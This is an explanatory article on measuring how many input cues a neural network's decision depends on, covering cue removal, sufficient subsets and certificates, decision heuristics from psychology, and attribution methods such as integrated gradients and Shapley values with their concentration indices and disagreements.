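# Measuring how many input cues a neural network decision depends on

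## What it means for a decision to depend on a cue

A neural network is a function with many numerical inputs and a large set of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit some task. An image classifier takes in tens of thousands of pixels and returns the name of an object, and a credit model takes in a few dozen facts about an applicant and returns yes or no. The field of explainable machine learning tries to account for such outputs, and one of its recurring problems is measuring how many of the inputs a given output depended on.

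The number of cues a decision depends on affects how much people should trust the network. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes hospital data in which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because doctors had treated them faster. A network whose output depended only on asthma history would rate some of the patients at highest risk as safe.

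In psychology, a cue is a piece of information that bears on a judgement. For a neural network, a cue is a unit of input whose influence someone wants to measure. A policy is the whole mapping from inputs to decisions that a trained network implements.

A standard neural network computes with every input, so counting the inputs it uses does not show how many cues a decision depends on. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. In a photograph of a dog, the blank sky in the corner therefore enters the calculation along with the dog's face. Most models cannot produce an output unless every input has some value (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*). Some networks have a first stage that picks out a few words of a text and a second stage that receives only those words, but the first stage still has to compute with the full text to choose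 them.

Using few cues therefore cannot mean reading few. It has to mean that the output changes only when those few change.

The number of cues a decision depends on varies with which output is measured. A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Darkening one pixel may move a score from 0.9300 to 0.9299 without changing the label. If any change counts as dependence, the score depends on nearly every cue, so the count for the score can be close to the total even when the count for the label is small. Covert and colleagues define a method by how it removes cues, which output it examines, and how it summarises the effect, and they classify 26 existing methods by these three choices.

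### The unit of counting

The number of cues a decision depends on can't be interpreted without knowing the unit used to count them. For example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 pixels, or 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the network's label depends on three of these patches, the count is either 3 patches or 768 pixels.

In text, too, the number of cues depends on what counts as one cue. Camburu uses a toy model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the phrase "very good" occurs, otherwise 0.7 if "nice" occurs, otherwise 0.6 if "good" occurs, and otherwise 0. A rating of 0.9 depends on two cues if the unit is the word, but on one if the unit is the phrase. When the input describes two options to choose between, the natural unit is the attribute, such as price or distance. Each attribute takes up two input slots, one per option. Psychologists count the two values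 as one cue, so counting input slots gives twice their number.

The choice of unit also affects the test's result. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value, so changing one rarely changes the decision, and a network can seem not to depend on any single pixel even when it depends heavily on one patch.

Correlated cues are hard to count. Suppose that income and rent rise and fall together in every record a lender holds. A policy that decides by income, one that decides by rent, and one that decides by the average of the two all make the same decisions on these records, so no amount of such data will show whether a policy depends on one cue or two. Records in which income and rent don't move together would show it, but the lender would have to make them up, and the test would then use inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure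 the function the network computes, which is defined even for unnatural inputs, or the information that each cue carries in the world as it is.

### Removing a cue

Since a network needs a value in every input slot, an investigator who wants to know what happens without a cue has to put something in its place. Removal means replacing a cue's value so that it no longer informs the network. The replacement takes one of four forms:

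- a fixed value, such as zero or a grey pixel
- the cue's average over the data
- a draw from the data, usually repeated many times, with the outputs averaged
- every possible value in turn

A cue's baseline is the reference value that stands in for it when it is absent. An investigator who draws the replacement from the data can take it from any record, or only from records that match the input on the cues left in place.

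A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's score is the product of two cues, each of which is 0 or 1. In the data, both cues are 1 in half of the examples and both are 0 in the other half. We take an input where both cues are 1, so the score is 1, and then keep the first cue and remove the second.

| What replaces the second cue | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed value 0 | 0 |
| Fixed value 1 | 1 |
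| Its average, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Draws from any record | 0 half the time, 1 half the time |
| Draws from records that match the first cue | always 1 |
| Every possible value | both 0 and 1 occur |

In the fifth row, the first cue is enough for the score of 1, but in the last row it is not. Both results are correct because they measure different things. The fifth row comes from matching draws, which measure information. Each cue determines the other in this data, so the first can stand in for the second. The last row comes from trying every value regardless of the data, which measures the function itself.

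Covert and colleagues argue that matching draws are the only form of removal consistent with the axioms of probability, but concede that they are hard to compute. The standard software for SHAP, a popular method for scoring the influence of inputs, draws from any record by default. Some widely used techniques remove information only partly. Blurring part of an image, for example, leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place, so the output can still depend on them. In text, a word can be deleted outright if the network accepts inputs of varying length. But deleting words or blanking patches can produce inputs unlike the training data, which introduces other errors into the count.

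### Sufficient subsets and necessary cues

After choosing how to remove cues, an investigator can run two tests. The first keeps a set of cues and removes all the others. If the decision stays the same, the set is a sufficient subset. The second removes a single cue and keeps the rest. If the decision changes, that cue is necessary.

The two tests can give very different numbers. In Camburu's toy model, if any rating above 0.5 counts as a favourable verdict, either "good" or "nice" is sufficient for a favourable verdict on the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice". Neither word is necessary, because the other would still produce that verdict. The number of necessary cues is therefore zero and the smallest sufficient subset has one member, even though two words affect the verdict. For the exact rating of 0.7, "nice" is both sufficient and necessary, and "good" is neither.

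Theoretical computer science has exact versions of both ideas for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, propose certificates as perhaps the simplest kind of explanation for a model's output. A certificate for the value of a Boolean function f at an input x is a set S of input positions such that f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. A certificate is a sufficient subset when removing an input means trying every possible value for it. The certificate complexity of f at x, written C(f, x), is the size of the smallest certificate, and C(f) is the largest value of C(f, x) over all inputs x.

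Sensitivity is the corresponding measure for necessary cues. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (Wellens, 2020) defines the sensitivity of f at x as the number of positions that change the output when flipped alone. A binary cue has only one other value, so flipping it tests every alternative, and sensitivity equals the number of necessary cues.

Every necessary cue belongs to every certificate. If a certificate left one out, flipping that cue would change the output while the input still agreed with the certificate, which contradicts the definition. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) gives the argument for blocks of cues. If flipping several cues together changes the output, every certificate must contain at least one of them, and any set that contains at least one cue from every such block is a certificate. The words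 "good" and "nice" form such a block. Removing either word alone doesn't change the output, but removing both does, so every certificate must include at least one of them.

Sensitivity at an input can therefore never exceed certificate complexity there. Wellens notes that for a monotone function, one in which changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the output, the two measures have the same maximum over all inputs. They can still differ at a particular input. For example, the favourable verdict is monotone in the presence of the two words. On a review with neither word, both measures equal 2, since adding either word would reverse the verdict and only the absence of both guarantees it. On the review with both words, sensitivity is 0 and certificate complexity is 1. Removing cues one at a time and counting how many removals change the decision therefore gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest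 sufficient subset, and that bound is sometimes zero.

### One decision and the whole policy

A policy can depend on many cues even if each of its decisions depends on few. The standard example is the address function, which *On the Relationship between Energy Complexity and other Boolean Function Measures* (2018) defines in general form. A six-bit version has two address bits and four data bits, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The address bits select one of the data bits, and the function outputs that bit's value.

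Suppose the address is 10 and the data bits, in order, are 0, 1, 1, 0. The output is data bit 10, which is 1. The two address bits and data bit 10 form a sufficient subset, because changing the other data bits cannot change the output while these three stay fixed. All three are also necessary here, because flipping either address bit selects a data bit that holds 0, and flipping data bit 10 changes the output to 0.

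Every input needs a certificate of at least three bits. If the certificate omits one address bit, either of two data bits could be the selected one, so it must include both of them and the remaining address bit, which again makes three. If it omits both address bits, it must include all four data bits. This can happen when all the data bits are 1, and it shows the difference between two senses of "smallest". The four data bits are then sufficient, and none can be dropped, because the address might point to the missing bit. This set is subset-minimal but not minimum-size, since the two address bits and the selected data bit are also sufficient. A search that discards cues until it can discard no more may therefore return four cues instead of three.

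Wellens defines a cue as relevant to a function if changing that cue alone changes the output for at least one input. All six bits are relevant to the policy, each data bit because some address selects it, even though three bits suffice for any single decision. This gap grows quickly with size. When ten address bits select among 1,024 data bits, 11 bits suffice for each decision, but the policy depends on all 1,034.

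A policy can depend on more cues overall than any single decision requires, but Wellens proves that the number of relevant cues is at most ½ · 4^C(f). If three binary cues suffice for every decision, the policy depends on no more than 32. With 11 per decision, the bound exceeds two million, so for most practical purposes a low count per decision does little to limit the count for the policy. The bound also uses the worst case over all inputs, while an investigator usually has only a sample. If every input in the sample had the address 10, flipping the three data bits not selected by that address would never change the output, so they would look irrelevant.

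### Three decision rules from psychology

Psychologists asked how many cues a decision uses well before anyone asked this about neural networks, and they described three rules that still serve as reference points. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) studied how to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Their data covered the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the major league. The soccer cue has a validity of 0.87, which means that when only one of the two cities has such a team, that city is the larger in 87% of pairs.

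Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that discriminates (favours one option over the other), and chooses the option that cue favours. The full version starts by choosing a city the person has heard of over one they have not, a step with no obvious equivalent in a network. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. The weighted sum multiplies each cue value by a weight, such as the cue's validity, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the larger total.

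Gigerenzer and Goldstein give an example in which the rules disagree about two cities, a and b. City a has a positive value on the most valid cue and b a negative one, so take-the-best picks a. Tallying counts two positive values for a and three for b, so it picks b. Weighting the positive values by validity gives 1.7 for a and 2.3 for b, which still favors b. Subtracting the negative values as well changes the totals to 1.0 for a and 0.8 for b, which favors a.

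Tallying and the weighted sum with similar weights are compensatory, because several weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one. Take-the-best is noncompensatory, because later cues cannot overturn the first cue that discriminates. Gigerenzer and Goldstein class neural networks as compensatory, which fairly describes their arithmetic but does not settle how a trained network decides. A network could add up every cue and still have a noncompensatory policy. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) states a theorem that if each weight in a weighted sum is larger than all the later weights together, as in ½, ¼, ⅛, the sum performs exactly as take-the-best does. When the first cue favours one option, the other two can add at most ¼ + ⅛ against it, which is less than ½.

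The three rules are points on one scale. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents propose theories of choice and test them on people recruited online. One of the resulting theories sets each cue's weight to its validity raised to a power. A power near 0 makes all weights nearly equal, as in tallying. A power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a large power gives take-the-best. With validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a power of 10 yields weights of about 0.35, 0.11 and 0.03, so the first cue outweighs the other two combined.

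Neural network inputs are mostly real numbers, and two options almost never have exactly the same value on a real-valued cue such as price. The first cue therefore nearly always discriminates, which reduces take-the-best to a rule with one cue. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) adds a threshold to each cue and ignores differences smaller than it. The thresholds improved accuracy considerably on data about car mileage but lowered it a little on two other data sets. Anyone comparing a network with take-the-best has to choose such thresholds, and the number of cues counted depends on that choice.

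### Frugality as the number of cues looked up

Psychologists measured the frugality of a rule as the average number of cues it looks up before deciding. Gigerenzer and colleagues illustrate this with the task of judging which of two American cities has more homelessness, using six cues that begin with rent control and end with public housing. The take-the-best rule checks the cues in order and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. For Los Angeles and Chicago, it stops at rent control, which only Los Angeles has. Chicago and New Orleans tie on that cue but differ on the second, the vacancy rate. Los Angeles and New York tie on the first five, so the sixth determines the decision. The study also tested a variant that tries the cues in random order. Over pairs drawn from 50 cities, one of these two rules averaged 2.1 lookups and the other 2.4, while the linear models always used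 all six cues.

An experimenter can directly observe which cues a person looks up. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a set-up that initially hides the payoffs of several gambles. Participants pay a fee for each click to reveal one payoff at a time, and the sequence of clicks shows their strategy.

Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016), in *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, break a heuristic down into a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. A standard network has no search or stopping rule, so it looks up every input on every pass. A network with weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛ would therefore get the worst possible frugality score, even though it makes the same decisions as take-the-best.

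The decisions alone also don't reveal which rule produced them, at least on natural data. Take-the-best works well partly because cues found early in the search predict those found later, as Lee and Zhang (2012) explain in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*. Where that holds, the first cue and the tally of all the cues will often favour the same option. Gigerenzer and Goldstein add that the redundancy of a set of cues has no meaning apart from the rule that uses them. Take-the-best ignores any cues after the point where its search stops, however strongly they correlate with the rest, whereas a weighted sum uses all of them.

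Sufficient subsets make it possible to count cues when there are no lookups to count. Suppose take-the-best decides at the third cue, where a cue is the pair of values that the two options have on one attribute. The first two cues are ties. If either were allowed to vary, it could favor the other option and reverse the choice, so both are necessary. The third is also necessary, and the three together are sufficient. If removing a cue means letting it take every possible value, the smallest sufficient subset therefore has exactly as many members as there were lookups. An investigator can in principle find this subset from outputs alone, without knowing whether any search took place.

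However, a very different rule can give the same number. Under tallying with five cues that all discriminate, any three that favour the winner are enough, because the other two cannot outnumber them, and no two are enough. The smallest sufficient subset again has three members, although no cue has priority over any other.

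## Counting cues from the concentration of attribution scores

An input with n cues has 2ⁿ subsets, so nobody can test every subset of an image's pixels to find the smallest sufficient one. Counting cues from attribution scores takes less computation. An attribution method gives each cue in an input a score, which is the part of one output credited to that cue. The quickest methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network. If a few cues hold most of the total score, an investigator may conclude that the output depended on few cues.

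### How the scores arise

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one cue changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the cue's value. For the output 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the gradients are 3 and 1, while gradient times input gives 3 and 4. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, call the gradient a sensitivity method and gradient times input a salience method. They applied both kinds to the same networks, which infer the decade from a map of global temperatures. The sensitivity methods did worse on complexity, meaning they spread the scores over more of the map.

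The gradient and gradient times input both fail as scores when an output saturates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Setting the cue x to zero would lower the output from 0.993 to 0, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so both scores are only 0.034.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over a straight path from a baseline input u to the actual input x. The score of cue i is

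IGᵢ = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(u + α(x − u)) dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at perhaps 200 points along the path. In the saturated example with a baseline of zero, the score is 0.993, the whole change in the output. With several cues, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(u), a property known as completeness.

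Shapley values, which come from game theory, are based on how much the output changes as cues are added one at a time, starting with none. A cue's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. These scores are also complete, but calculating them exactly requires the output for all 2ⁿ subsets, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate them from a sample of subsets.

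Shapley values can be the same whether each cue is sufficient alone or the cues are jointly necessary. In the earlier film review containing "good" and "nice", either word produces a favourable verdict. The output is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. Whichever word is added first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 0.5 across orders. If the verdict instead required both words, whichever was added second would raise the output to 1, and each word would again average 0.5. The scores are identical, although the smallest sufficient subset has one word in the first case and two in the second.

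### From scores to a number of cues

To turn scores into a count, an investigator first takes their absolute values, because scores can be negative, and divides each by the total to get shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 total 16, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Four indices summarise how concentrated such shares are.

| Index | Calculation | Result |
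|---|---|---|
| Number of cues holding 90% of the total | the top three hold 0.875, the top four 0.9375 | 4 |
| Gini index | (−4×1 − 2×1 + 0×2 + 2×4 + 4×8) / (5×16) | 0.425 |
| Exponential of the entropy | e^1.30 | about 3.7 |
| One over the sum of squared shares | 1 / 0.336 | about 3.0 |

The Gini index of n absolute scores, sorted from smallest to largest, is the sum of 2i − n − 1 times the i-th score, divided by n times the total of the scores. It is 0 when all scores are equal and (n − 1)/n when only one cue has a nonzero score. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over each cue's share p of the total.

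The last two indices in the table are effective numbers of cues. An effective number is the number of equally weighted cues that would give the same concentration as the observed scores. With k equal shares, the entropy is ln k and the sum of squared shares is 1/k, so both indices equal k. The Gini index also converts into an effective number, n(1 − Gini). When k of n cues have equal scores and the rest score zero, the Gini index is 1 − k/n, so this number is k. In the example, it is 5 × 0.575, or about 2.9.

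The threshold index depends heavily on the threshold chosen, and in the example it is three at 80% and five at 95%. It also ignores how the cues above the cut divide their share. Small shares influence the entropy more than they influence the sum of squared shares, which the largest shares dominate. The indices differ widely when many cues have tiny scores, which is common for pixels. Suppose one cue holds half the total and 1,000 others split the other half equally. The 90% index is 801, the converted Gini index about 502, the exponential of the entropy about 63, and one over the sum of squared shares 4.0. Reporting only one of these numbers leaves out information the reader needs.

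The raw Gini index also rises when an input has more irrelevant cues. Adding five cues with a score of zero to the example raises it from 0.425 to 0.71 but leaves all the effective numbers unchanged. Raw Gini values are therefore comparable only when the inputs have the same number of cues. The same limit applies to Gini values computed for a network's internal features or for weights fitted to its decisions.

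Converting scores to shares also discards their signs and overall size. Scores of +6 and −5 yield shares of about 0.55 and 0.45, although the two cues together move the output by only 1. Scores of +0.006 and −0.005 yield the same shares, although those cues hardly affect the output.

### Why concentrated scores need not mean few cues

Many of these indices were first introduced to measure how easy an explanation is to read. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, and observe that the formulas in use measure some form of size. A short explanation is convenient for the reader even if the network used many cues.

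Attribution scores also divide up a numerical output, and the decision may need fewer cues than the output does. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for single-layer networks, in which each cue's integrated gradient is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline. In the network with weights ½, ¼ and ⅛, which makes the same choices as take-the-best, the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 when all three cues favour the same option by the same margin. The effective number of cues is then 2.3 by squared shares and 2.6 by entropy, although the first cue alone is sufficient for the choice.

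Nguyen and Martínez (2020), in *On Quantitative Aspects of Model Interpretability*, connect the scores to the output with a measure they call effective complexity. They rank the cues by absolute score, hold the top k at their actual values, and let the rest vary. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which the expected change in the output, measured by a loss function, stays below a chosen tolerance. As a simplified example, suppose the output is the sum of the contributions 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and removing a cue sets its contribution to zero. Keeping only the top three cues changes the output by 2, and keeping only the top two changes it by 4, so with a tolerance of 3 the effective complexity is three.

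This is close to a search for a sufficient subset, except that the attribution scores determine the order in which cues are added. If a method ranks an important cue low, the count will be inflated, because every cue ranked above it has to be added first. The tolerance must also be chosen, but it has a plain meaning, unlike a 90% share of the total score.

#### Adversarial training and the Gini index

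Concentration is most informative when an investigator compares two networks on the same inputs with the same attribution method. Chalasani and colleagues did this in an early study of adversarial training, which changes each input of a training example by up to a small amount ε, choosing the changes that most increase the network's error. In a one-layer network, this adds a term inside the loss function equal to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the weights of weakly predictive cues shrink towards zero.

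The study compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, a standard technique that directly penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The table shows how much each method increased the average Gini index of the integrated gradients relative to ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Adversarial training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
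| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |
| Mushroom (table of attributes) | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spambase (table of attributes) | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |

The two techniques had nearly the same effect on the tabular data, where the models had one layer. On images, where the networks were deep, adversarial training concentrated the scores far more. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a rise of 0.06 in the Gini index corresponds to about 47 fewer equally weighted pixels. For the one-layer models, the theory connects a higher index to smaller weights. For the deep networks, the only evidence is the scores, and a higher index does not by itself show that fewer pixels could change the label.

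#### Concentration from noise and from the method

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) provides evidence that concentration can come from the attribution method. The paper describes several methods in one framework, in which the output changes a little at each step along the path from baseline to input and each method divides this change among the cues. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to each cue's gradient. A variant called IDGI uses the squared gradient. The paper's own method, ERIG, divides each cue's squared gradient by a number called the temperature and weights the cue by the exponential of the result.

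The consequences are easy to calculate for a linear model with weights 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, where every cue equals 1 and the baseline is 0. The effective number of cues, calculated from squared shares, is 3.0 with integrated gradients and 1.7 with IDGI. With ERIG, the same model gives 1.0 or 4.6, depending on whether the user sets the temperature to 3 or 100.

Myana and colleagues also computed concentration measures for six attribution methods on six image classifiers. By entropy, ERIG produced the most concentrated scores on all six networks. By the Gini index, IDGI came first on five of them and ERIG ranked in the middle. The researchers attribute the difference to the shape of the maps, since IDGI puts much of its total on a few isolated pixels with extreme values but leaves a noisy background. Part of the difference may come from preprocessing, because they calculated the entropy from a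 greyscale rendering of the scores and the Gini index from a different one.

They considered the isolated pixels mostly noise. IDGI's high-scoring regions overlapped least with the labelled object on every network. On ResNet101, a widely used classifier, the overlap was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for ERIG. Overlap is imperfect evidence, since a network may depend on the background. A second argument requires no assumption about what the network uses. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a score map destroys any relation between the scores and the image but leaves the entropy and the Gini index unchanged. These indices depend only on the values, not their positions, so they cannot distinguish a few important pixels from a few erratic ones.

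### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − uᵢ, so a cue whose value equals its baseline scores zero no matter how the network uses it. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. Most of an MNIST image is black, so even an ordinary network can have concentrated scores on such data. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report changes in the Gini index.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on simulated data in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The four cues average 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. For a network that has learned this formula perfectly, the integrated gradients at the input (1, 2, 1, 0) are as follows.

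| Baseline | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Effective number (squared shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Average of each cue | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.4 | 2.7 |

The count is the same in both rows, but X₂ has the largest score in the first and a score of zero in the second. The score measures X₂'s total contribution with the zero baseline, but only its contribution beyond its average value with the average baseline, which is zero here because X₂ is at its average. At other inputs, such as (0, 2, 0, 0), the count also changes, from 1.0 with the zero baseline to 1.9 with the average one.

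Shapley values similarly depend on how the investigator removes cues. Suppose a lender's model returns 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores rent. Income and rent are both high in half the records and both low in the other half. Consider an applicant for whom both are high. If the investigator fills in absent cues with values drawn from any record, income gets a score of 0.5 and rent gets 0. If the values come only from records that match the cues present, each gets 0.25, because knowing the rent is enough to predict the output. The effective number of cues is one in the first case and two in the second. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of draw are equivalent only when the cues are independent.

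The baseline's effect also varies between networks, so a finding that it hardly matters on one may not hold for another. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines for ERIG on two image classifiers. The constant baselines, such as black, white or the average colour, all produced similar overlaps with the labelled object. A baseline of Gaussian noise cut the overlap from 0.13 to 0.03 on EVA-02 but left it almost unchanged on ResNet101.

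### When attribution methods disagree

People who use these methods regularly get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement between two methods:

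- feature agreement, the share of the top k cues that both methods have in common
- rank agreement, the share that both methods also place at the same rank
- sign agreement, the share to which both methods also give the same sign
- signed rank agreement, the share that matches in both rank and sign
- rank correlation, the correlation between the two orderings over a chosen set of cues
- pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs of cues that both methods put in the same order

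Suppose one method's top three cues are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another method's are income (+), age (−) and rent (−). Feature agreement is 2/3, because both lists contain income and age. The other three top-k measures are 1/3, because only income has the same rank or the same sign in both lists.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies. On COMPAS, a set of court records with seven cues per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most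 pairs, although feature agreement reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input.

Feature agreement can overstate how similar two rankings are. Any two sets of five cues out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement for the top five on COMPAS can never fall below 0.6. Rank agreement can understate the similarity. If one method moves the top word to eleventh place and all the other words move up by one, rank agreement is zero even though the two lists contain the same words in nearly the same order.

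For images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when the cues were large regions of the picture, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when the cues were pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the cues may explain the gap. However, the methods also differed between the two cases, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of cue size from the effect of the methods.

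None of the six measures uses the size of the scores, and 24 of the 25 data scientists considered the sizes incomparable between methods. Concentration indices depend on those sizes, so two methods could agree perfectly on all six measures and still give different counts. For example, in the linear model with weights 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, integrated gradients and IDGI put the cues in the same order with the same signs, but the effective numbers are 3.0 and 1.7.

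#### Different methods measure different things

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. Before treating a disagreement as substantive, they recommend checking that both methods explain the same numerical output with the same unit, comparing how the methods remove cues and which baselines they use, and measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement is about the same quantity only if it remains after these checks.

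Krishna and colleagues' own results on COMPAS support this reply. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Koenen and Wright group the methods similarly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to small changes. Gradient times input approximates each cue's contribution relative to a fixed reference, usually zero, and integrated gradients lets the user choose the reference. A final group, based on Shapley values, measures contributions relative to the average prediction.

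Adding a second cue to the saturated example shows how saturation affects the count. Let the output be (1 − e^(−5x₁)) + 0.5x₂, with both cues at 1 and a baseline of zero. Gradient times input gives scores of 0.034 and 0.5, for an effective number of 1.1. Integrated gradients gives 0.993 and 0.5, for an effective number of 1.8. The two results are compatible because the first method describes the slope at the input and the second describes the whole path from the baseline. But the first result is misleading for an investigator who wants to count the cues whose removal matters, because it gives almost no weight to the cue whose removal would lower the output most.

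#### Choosing the number of top cues for each example

Some disagreement between attribution methods comes from comparing the same number of top cues for every method and input. If a method gives high scores to two words and low scores to the rest, its top five include three words that hardly matter, and another method's top five will probably include a different three. If seven words have nearly equal scores, a list of five leaves out two almost at random.

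*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses the attribution scores to determine the number of top cues. The method selects each word that scores higher than both its neighbours and above the sentence's average. For the scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the average is about 0.32 and the peaks are 0.6 and 0.5, so there are two top cues. The word with 0.45 does not count because its neighbour scores higher.

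The test used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The agreement score is the share of methods that select a word, averaged over all words that at least one method selects. If two methods select four words each and have two in common, the two shared words count as 1 and the other four as ½, so the average is 0.67. Two methods with no words in common would still score 0.5.

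Selecting peaks mainly helped gradient times input and integrated gradients. For gradient times input, it raised the summed agreement with the other methods by 0.10 compared with selecting one word per sentence, but by only 0.02 compared with selecting four, the average number that human annotators highlighted. Neither method gained when the fixed number was above five. The improvement is therefore largest when the fixed number is badly chosen.

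The peak rule also counts something closer to phrases than words, because in a phrase such as "a man in a suit" it tends to pick one word and skip its high-scoring neighbours. The rule is meaningless for a table of attributes, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. The number of peaks also varied with the attribution method, averaging 4.5 per sentence for Partition SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and 7.3 for integrated gradients. The methods selected more similar sets of words than before, but their average counts still differed by almost three.

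### Scores and the effect of changing a cue

Even if all the methods agreed, a cue's score might not show what happens when the cue changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each cue, a cue's score depends only on its own function.

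The theorem's core result concerns an input, one of its cues, and a small interval around that cue's value. For any behaviour of the output as the cue moves across the interval, and any score for the cue, some model has both that behaviour and that score. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the interval and that the class of models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

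Two models, each with a single cue, illustrate the idea. The cue's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. In the first model, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the cue goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. In the second, the output falls from 0 to −1 as the cue goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises steadily, passing through 0 when the cue is 1. By completeness, the score equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first model's score is therefore 1, even though small changes to the cue around 1 have no effect on the output. The second model's score is 0, even though its output changes twice as fast as the cue at that point.

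Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output responds to this cue" and "it does not". If the test's rate of correct answers is measured on the model it most often gets wrong for each behaviour, the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Anyone who leaves low-scoring cues out of a count makes the same inference.

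This theorem compares models and would hold even if every complete and linear attribution method gave identical scores. It therefore does not prove that attribution methods must disagree with one another, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof.

The theorem also concerns small changes near the input, which differ from replacing a cue with its baseline. In both one-cue models, the score equals the effect of that replacement. The same is true when a model is a sum of separate functions of its cues, but not when cues interact. In the film review, "good" has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing it alone doesn't change the output because "nice" is still there.

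A worst-case result does not show whether scores are informative for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined a simple family of models, ax^n − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score's sign was opposite to the true direction of change in between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and varied single cues by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a cue would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded to the cue at all. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which rarely has much effect.

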